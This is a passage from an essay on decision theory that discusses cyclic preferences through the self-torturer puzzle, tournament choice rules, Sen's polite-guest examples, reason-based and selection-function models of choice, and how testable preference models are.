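*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) may present the hardest case for the view that every cycle is a mistake. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up by one, he receives $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. According to White (2017), at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to have the device switched off. He therefore prefers 0 to 1,000, and his preferences form a cycle.

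If he follows his preferences one step at a time, he ends up in agony, even though nobody is exploiting him and he never returns to where he started.

Foresight helps him, but it makes his decision depend on how many settings there are at the far end of the dial, which he will never reach. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 100 apart, and the lower one otherwise, and that once he stops he can't start again. At 899 he would stop, because going on would take him to 1,000, which is 101 settings away. Knowing this, he would also stop at 798 if he got there, and so on down in steps of 101 until 91. Starting from 0, he therefore goes to 91 and collects $910,000. If the dial went up to 1,010 instead, by the same reasoning he would not start at all.

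Andreou's answer is that people sort options into categories, such as terrible, poor, good and great, as well as comparing them in pairs. Thoma (2024) explains the proposal in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, and Andreou develops it in *Choosing Well* (2023). On this proposal, a rational person should not make a series of choices that leaves her in a lower category than she could have reached. The self-torturer may keep his cyclic preferences, but he has to stop while his situation is still good, even though he would prefer to go one setting further. The rule has to apply to the whole series of choices because no single step takes him from clearly good to clearly worse.

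Thoma doubts that the categories are necessary. If we judge a whole series of choices together and use the uncovered-choice rule, preferences alone may be enough. Option X covers option Y if the person prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything she prefers Y to. The rule forbids ending up with a covered option. In the money pump, flat A covers "A with $1 less", so the tenant may end up with any of the three flats but may not pay to keep A. For the self-torturer in the example above, setting 0 covers every setting over 200, and nothing covers the settings from 0 to 200. He may therefore take up to $2,000,000, and this limit no longer depends on the length of the dial.

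Thoma could think of no case in which the rule would allow an option from an unnecessarily low category, unless the person's preferences or categories were mistaken. The dial seems to be such a case. Suppose the man thinks setting 50 is great and setting 200 is merely good, with 100 on the border. The rule allows 200 because he prefers 200 to 100 and 100 to 50, but Andreou's rule would exclude it. A model that recorded only his pairwise preferences would therefore leave out these categories, which could guide his choice.

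Categories alone are not enough either. If all three flats are good, A with $3 less is presumably good too, so the categories give the tenant no reason to avoid the pump. Andreou therefore adds a principle against ending up with an option that is worse than another available option in one respect and otherwise the same.

Both answers sometimes require people to choose against their preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational. But anyone with cyclic preferences who has to choose from all three options will prefer another option to the one she chooses. Gustafsson would say that this is what is wrong with cyclic preferences, while Andreou and Thoma would say that choosing against a preference is not a sign of irrationality when the cycle makes it unavoidable.

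### Transitivity as a modelling assumption

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks it is misguided to look for a single verdict on whether cyclic preferences are a mistake. Researchers use "rational" to mean different things. Psychologists and philosophers often mean good reasoning, economists mean consistent choice, and biologists mean behaviour that maximises reproductive success. Veit argues that transitivity is an idealisation like others in science, and that modellers should adopt or drop it depending on the model's purpose.

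These standards can conflict. Veit describes a model by the biologist Alasdair Houston and colleagues in which an animal has to survive the winter. It chooses among three ways of finding food, which offer the same amount but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk from predators. To have the best chance of surviving, the animal must make intransitive choices when its energy reserves are moderate. An economist who looked only at the separate choices would call them inconsistent, even though a biologist would call the strategy optimal.

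Veit concludes from this that we should often judge a strategy rather than the individual choices. Doing so can make an apparent cycle reasonable, but it doesn't show that a cycle in preferences over final results is reasonable. The animal always aims to stay alive, and a utility function could represent that aim, whereas the tenant's cycle is in what she wants.

Veit's approach works well when the purpose is prediction. Someone forecasting which of two flats the tenant will choose should keep her cycle if it improves the forecasts, whether or not it is rational. Someone estimating demand for thousands of flats might reasonably give each one a score and accept a few errors. But an adviser who has to recommend a flat to the tenant is trying to give her what she wants, and that purpose doesn't settle whether to keep the cycle. The adviser still has to decide whether the cycle is part of what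 she wants.

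## The limits of preference-based models of choice

An adviser who respects the tenant's cycle still can't use it to recommend a flat, since for each flat there is another the tenant prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that preferences should be transitive because they are supposed to guide choice, and a cycle over three options doesn't. It also gives the reply that some real preferences never guide choice. For example, people have preferences about how a lottery turns out, although nobody chooses the result.

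### Choosing from a cycle

One solution is to add a rule that turns pairwise preferences into a choice from the whole menu. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, surveys such rules, most of which come from the theory of voting. These rules ignore the names of the options, so with the tenant's symmetrical cycle they select all three flats.

The rules start to differ with four options. Suppose the tenant finds another flat, D, which she prefers to A but not to B or C.

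| Flat | Flats it beats |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C and D |
| C | A and D |
| D | A |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so no smaller group of flats beats every flat outside it, and the top cycle contains all four. The uncovered set contains only A, B and C. D is left out because C covers it, meaning that C beats D and also beats A, the only flat that D beats.

| Rule | Flats selected |
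|---|---|
| Top cycle | A, B, C and D |
| Uncovered set | A, B and C |
| Most pairwise wins | B and C |
| Top of the nearest ranking | B |

The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, as *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) notes. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) explains the difference by treating both rules as ways of deleting preferences. The top cycle deletes every preference that belongs to a cycle, here all six. The uncovered set deletes only those that belong to a cycle of three. This leaves only C over D, which Nishimura's transitive core would also keep. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the longer cycle is a reason to doubt that C is better than D. It seems a weak reason here, because the two flats do equally well against A and B.

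Counting wins has a different weakness, which is that it counts wins over similar options separately. If C and D are two flats in the same building, B gets credit for beating both. Without D, the tenant's three original flats would tie, but adding D eliminates A, although A still beats B. Brandt and colleagues describe a condition that prevents this by requiring a rule to pick the best options from the best groups of similar options. In this example, the uncovered set does so by keeping A, B and the better of C and D. Counting wins can also give a different answer when applied to its own shortlist. It selects B and C from the four flats, but only B from those two alone.

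*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) proves that the top cycle is the only voting rule based on majority margins that meets two mild conditions and gives voters no incentive to misreport their preferences. This argument for the top cycle doesn't apply to the tenant, because she is choosing for herself and there are no voters who could misreport.

Her choices could at least show which rule she follows. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, use a condition that permits cycles but requires that someone who accepts X and rejects Y on one menu never accepts Y and rejects X on another. Anyone who follows the top cycle meets this condition. A tenant who follows the uncovered set would break it, because she accepts A and rejects D when all four flats are available but takes D over A when only those two are.

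Neither rule determines which flat the tenant should sign for. *Two-stage majoritarian choice* (Horan and Sprumont, 2022) proposes rules that always select one option. These rules use a fixed ranking to split the pairwise preferences into two sets, neither containing a cycle, and apply one set after the other. Suppose the tenant viewed the three original flats in the order A, B, C, and first applies any preference for a flat she saw later. Her preference for C over A eliminates A, and she then takes B over C. If she had viewed them in the order B, C, A, she would have eliminated B and taken C. Her choice depends on the viewing order, which has nothing to do with how good the flats are. The unbeaten mixture avoids favouring a flat for this kind of reason, but only by leaving the decision to chance.

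### The polite guest

All these rules start from pairwise preferences, but some sensible behaviour does not depend on those preferences in the way the rules require. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake on offer. Let x be a small slice, y a medium one and z a large one.

| Slices on offer | Slice the guest takes |
|---|---|
| x and y | x |
| x and z | x |
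| y and z | y |
| x, y and z | y |

The guest's choices from pairs contain no cycle and rank x first, y second and z third. Every rule in the table for the four flats would therefore select x from the full plate, but the guest takes y.

Allowing cyclic preferences doesn't help. If the guest always takes a slice she likes at least as much as everything else on offer, then choosing only x from x and y means she prefers x to y. She would still prefer x to y after the host brought out z, so she could not take y.

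*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that judging whether a set of choices is consistent requires looking at something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two more of Sen's examples, which work differently. In one, a guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple if there are two. In the other, someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's home than stay in, but stays in if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

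In the cocaine example, the visitor learns something from the menu. The visitor might rank tea in a drug-free home first, staying in second, tea in a home where people use cocaine third, and taking cocaine last. If the acquaintance offers only tea, the visitor can hope the home is drug-free. The offer of cocaine rules that out, so staying in becomes the best option. One transitive ranking of outcomes and the visitor's uncertainty explain both choices. In the apple example, the guest learns nothing new about the first apple when a second is added, which only makes it polite to take one.

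### The conditions that mark the boundary

Two conditions separate choices that a preference relation can explain from those it can't:

- Contraction: if someone chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that includes it.
- Expansion: if she chooses an option from each of two menus, she also chooses it from the combined menu.

Suppose we know which options someone would accept from every menu drawn from a finite set, and she can accept more than one. Her choices meet both conditions exactly when some preference relation explains them, meaning that she accepts an option if and only if she considers it at least as good as everything else on the menu. The relation can be intransitive, as the coffee drinker's is, but it can't contain a cycle.

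A utility function also requires the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a person ever accepts X when Y is available, then she also accepts X whenever she accepts Y from a menu that includes X. The coffee drinker violates this axiom. She would accept either cup 150 or cup 300 when offered only those two, but when cup 0 is also available, she would accept cup 0 or cup 150 and reject cup 300.

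| Person | Choices from pairs | Choice from all three | Contraction | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ranks the flats A, B, C | A ranking | A | Holds | Holds |
| Tenant who chooses like the arbitrator | A cycle | B | Fails | Holds |
| Tenant who would accept any of the three | A cycle | A, B or C | Fails | Holds |
| Polite guest | A ranking | The medium slice | Fails | Fails |

Anyone with a cycle violates contraction, because whichever flat she takes from all three, she would turn it down in one of the pairs. She can still satisfy expansion, as the top cycle and the uncovered set both do. The guest, like the commuter, violates expansion too, because she takes x over y and x over z but doesn't take x from all three.

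Bossert and Suzumura explain the guest's choices with a preference relation by modelling the norm separately. The model lists which options the norm forbids on each menu, and the person chooses the best of the rest. If the norm forbids the largest slice and the guest prefers bigger slices, the model reproduces all four of her choices. The model would be wrong if the host added a fourth, even larger slice and the guest then took only x, because no preference relation combined with this norm could explain both that choice and her choice of y from x, y and z.

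This test works only if the modeller knows the norm in advance. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on where the list of forbidden choices comes from. A modeller who could write the list after seeing what the person chose could forbid everything else, and the model would then fit any behaviour. Fully redescribing the options is uninformative for the same reason.

### Reasons that vary with the context

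*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) presents a model of choice that starts from reasons instead of options. In this model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties. One part of the model specifies which properties matter to her in each context, and the other is a preference relation over bundles of those properties.

Their example is a basket of fruit. Polite Pauline cares about size, and about whether a fruit is the last of its kind. She ranks the possible bundles in this order:

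1. big and polite to take
2. medium and polite to take
3. small and polite to take
4. big
5. medium
6. small

If the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because the banana is the last one. If it holds two big bananas, she takes a banana. Her choices reverse with the menu, but her ranking of bundles stays the same. The cake example works the same way if the relevant property is that a slice is not the largest.

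Weak-willed William chooses as Pauline does until someone adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket. The smell makes him forget about politeness, and he takes the big banana. The context changes which properties matter to him. The same properties always matter to Pauline, but one of them concerns how the fruit relates to the rest of the basket.

The tenant could resemble William. Seeing all three flats together may make her think only about size, in which case she takes B. If she instead keeps comparing them by majority on all three criteria, her preferences over bundles are cyclic and she still has no best option. Adding reasons to the model therefore explains her choice from the full menu only if the modeller also knows how the menu affects her reasons.

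A model of this kind can fail to fit a person's choices, depending on which properties the modeller allows. The person must treat options alike if they have the same properties in a given context. Their choices must also satisfy a version of the condition that determines which choices ordinary preference relations can represent, applied to bundles of properties. The polite guest's choices don't fit if size is the only property, but they do if the modeller adds the property of being the largest slice. However, a modeller who gave every menu its own property could fit any choices between options that differ in their properties, since no bundle would appear on two menus.

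A reason-based model's advantage over a list of preferences is clearest with new options. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that the properties that matter to someone can be recombined in new ways. Suppose Pauline is offered a pineapple, which is not in a ranking of the fruit she has seen. The model still predicts whether she will take it if she has chosen before between polite and impolite fruit of the same sizes. The prediction is correct as long as the same reasons explain her choices in the new setting.

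### Rules that take the whole decision as input

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) doesn't require a preference relation. It describes a decision as a function p that assigns an outcome p(x) to each available action x. A selection function takes the whole of p as input and returns the actions the person finds acceptable. Maximising utility is a special case, in which the selection function returns the actions whose outcomes have the highest utility.

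Selection functions can also describe other habits. One diner always orders the second most expensive wine, which is the polite guest's rule applied to prices. Another person prefers the outcome closest to the average of everything available. A third takes the most profitable legal action unless an illegal one pays more than a certain threshold, in which case he takes whatever pays most.

A selection function can also depend on how actions lead to outcomes. In one example, a driver likes three beaches equally. One highway leads to the first, two to the second and three to the third. He drives to the third because having more routes makes him less likely to get stuck in traffic. A preference relation over beaches would show only that he is indifferent.

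Another example is a judge on a panel of three who wants to have voted for the winner, whoever that is. No ranking of the contestants explains his choices. His selection function returns every vote x for which p(x) = x, meaning that the contestant he votes for wins. If the other two judges both vote for contestant A, he votes for A. If they split, his own vote decides the result, so he is happy with either contestant.

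A utility function could explain the judge's choice by giving 1 to any vote that matches the result and 0 to any other. Hedges and colleagues object that the modeller would have to work out the result of each vote before assigning these utilities. The judge would then only have to choose 1 over 0, and the model would leave out the problem he has to solve.

"Higher-order" in the paper's title has its meaning from mathematics and computer science, where a higher-order function takes other functions as inputs or returns them. A selection function is higher-order in this sense because it takes p as an input. The term does not refer to preferences about preferences, so someone can follow a selection function without having any view about her own preferences. A selection function that has Jeffrey's smoker light a cigarette does not show that he wishes he preferred not to.

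Hedges and colleagues offer selection functions as a common language for different models and do not try to say which model suits which case. The language excludes almost nothing, because whatever someone chooses from each menu, some selection function returns those choices. A testable prediction requires a particular rule, such as ordering the second most expensive wine.

### How much a model forbids

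This generality has a drawback, which also affects models that use only pairwise preferences. With n options and no ties, there are n(n - 1)/2 pairs and therefore 2^(n(n - 1)/2) possible patterns of preference. A utility function allows only the n! patterns that are rankings. A pair function can take either sign for each pair, so it rules out none of the patterns.

| Options | Allowed by a utility function | Allowed by a pair function | Utility function's share |
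|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion | 0.00001% |

The last column also gives the chance that a utility function would fit the choices of someone who decided every pair by tossing a coin. A fit is therefore weak evidence that a person has a ranking when there are three options, but very strong evidence when there are ten. A pair function would fit the coin-tosser's choices every time, so its fit to someone's pairwise choices is no evidence for it. By McGarvey's theorem, the same is true of majority rule with an unlimited number of criteria.

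A model can allow cycles without being too flexible. Tversky's threshold rule allows only five patterns for his lotteries, far fewer than a utility function does. The chances and prizes determine what the person compares, so only the threshold can vary, whereas the more flexible pair function lets the modeller choose a separate number for every pair.

Choices from larger menus also test these models. With three options, there are 24 ways to pick one option from each pair and one from the full menu. A utility function allows six of these. The shortlist method allows 12, the same six plus those that combine either cycle of pairwise choices with any choice from the full menu. Selection functions allow all 24, including the polite guest's pattern, which the shortlist method excludes.

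### Restrictions that make a model testable

In consumer theory, a pair function without restrictions can explain any purchases, because it could be zero everywhere. The shopper would then be indifferent between all bundles and might buy anything. Aguiar and colleagues rule this out with two restrictions. The function must rise when the first bundle contains more of any good, and it must never rank each of two bundles above the other. A function that meets both restrictions can explain a set of purchases exactly when no two of them contradict each other directly.

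In one example, two purchases contradict each other. The first good costs $1 and the second costs $2. A shopper spends $6 on six units of the first good, although two units of the second would have cost only $4. The price of the second good then rises to $3, and she spends $6 on two units of it, although six units of the first good would still have cost $6.

At the original prices, she could have bought one unit of the first good and two and a half of the second for $6, which is more of both goods than her later bundle contains. She bought six units of the first good instead, so she must strictly prefer them to the later bundle. But her later purchase implies that she likes the later bundle at least as much as the six units. No pair function that meets the restrictions can represent both preferences.

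Evidence from shops and laboratories suggests that this limit is useful. According to Aguiar and colleagues, studies routinely find purchases that no increasing utility function can explain, but direct contradictions are much less common. The data must cover at least three goods to show whether a person's choices require the more general model. With only two goods, any purchases that avoid direct contradictions also fit a utility function.

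Even a pair function that passes this test may not predict what a shopper will buy next. At new prices, for every bundle she can afford, there might be another affordable one she prefers, as with the tenant choosing among all three flats. Aguiar and colleagues give additional conditions that exclude cycles of particular lengths and allow the model to predict demand. A modeller who wants forecasts may therefore have to exclude some of the cycles that made a pair function attractive.

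### Whether a good fit reveals preferences

If a restricted model fits everything someone has chosen, whether she has the preferences in the model depends partly on what preferences are. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. On that view, if a model fits all her choices, including those she would make from other menus, there is nothing more to discover about her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists have not followed him and now treat preferences as mental evaluations. On this view, a model can fit someone's choices and still be wrong about her preferences.

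The wine diner shows how this can happen. Suppose the menu has bottles at $20, $30 and $40, and he orders the one at $30. He might like that wine best, or he might be following one of two rules about prices.

| Prices on the menu | Likes the $30 wine best | Orders the second most expensive | Orders the one closest to the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, $30, $40 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $20, $30, $40, $45 | $30 | $40 | $30 |
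| $5, $20, $30, $40 | $30 | $30 | $20 |

All three explanations fit the first menu, but the other two menus distinguish between them. Only the first explains his choice by a preference for a particular wine. Knowing which explanation is right could help the restaurant, since adding a $45 bottle would make him spend more only if his rule is to order the second most expensive wine.

Observing choices from new menus doesn't always reveal why a person chooses as they do. Dietrich and List describe a voter who picks experienced candidates in one election and young ones in another, when every candidate is either young or experienced, but not both. The voter may like experience, dislike youth or care about both, and no choice among these candidates can show which. A young candidate with a long political career could make it possible to distinguish these explanations, but there may never be such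 a candidate.

Two models can also match every observed choice but make different predictions about future ones. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, takes any fruit at random unless there is chocolate in the basket. The smell of chocolate makes him hungry, so he takes the largest fruit. In one model, he thinks about size only when he smells chocolate. In the other, he always notices both size and chocolate but is indifferent to size when there is no chocolate. Dietrich and List prove that every model in which reasons change with the context has a counterpart like the second, in which they stay the same.

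Suppose that, without chocolate, observers have seen Coco choose only between small and medium fruit, and he now faces a big one and a small one. The first model predicts that he will be indifferent, because without chocolate he ignores size. The second makes no prediction, because it treats big fruit without chocolate as something new. Even if the first model's prediction is correct, this doesn't refute the second model, because we could add to it that he is indifferent in this case too.

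Dietrich and List suggest gathering evidence other than choices, for example by asking people what they considered or measuring how their brains respond to particular properties. They also suspect that people know more about which properties they are considering than about what made them consider those properties. Coco could truthfully report that he is looking for the biggest fruit, without realising that the smell of chocolate made him do so.
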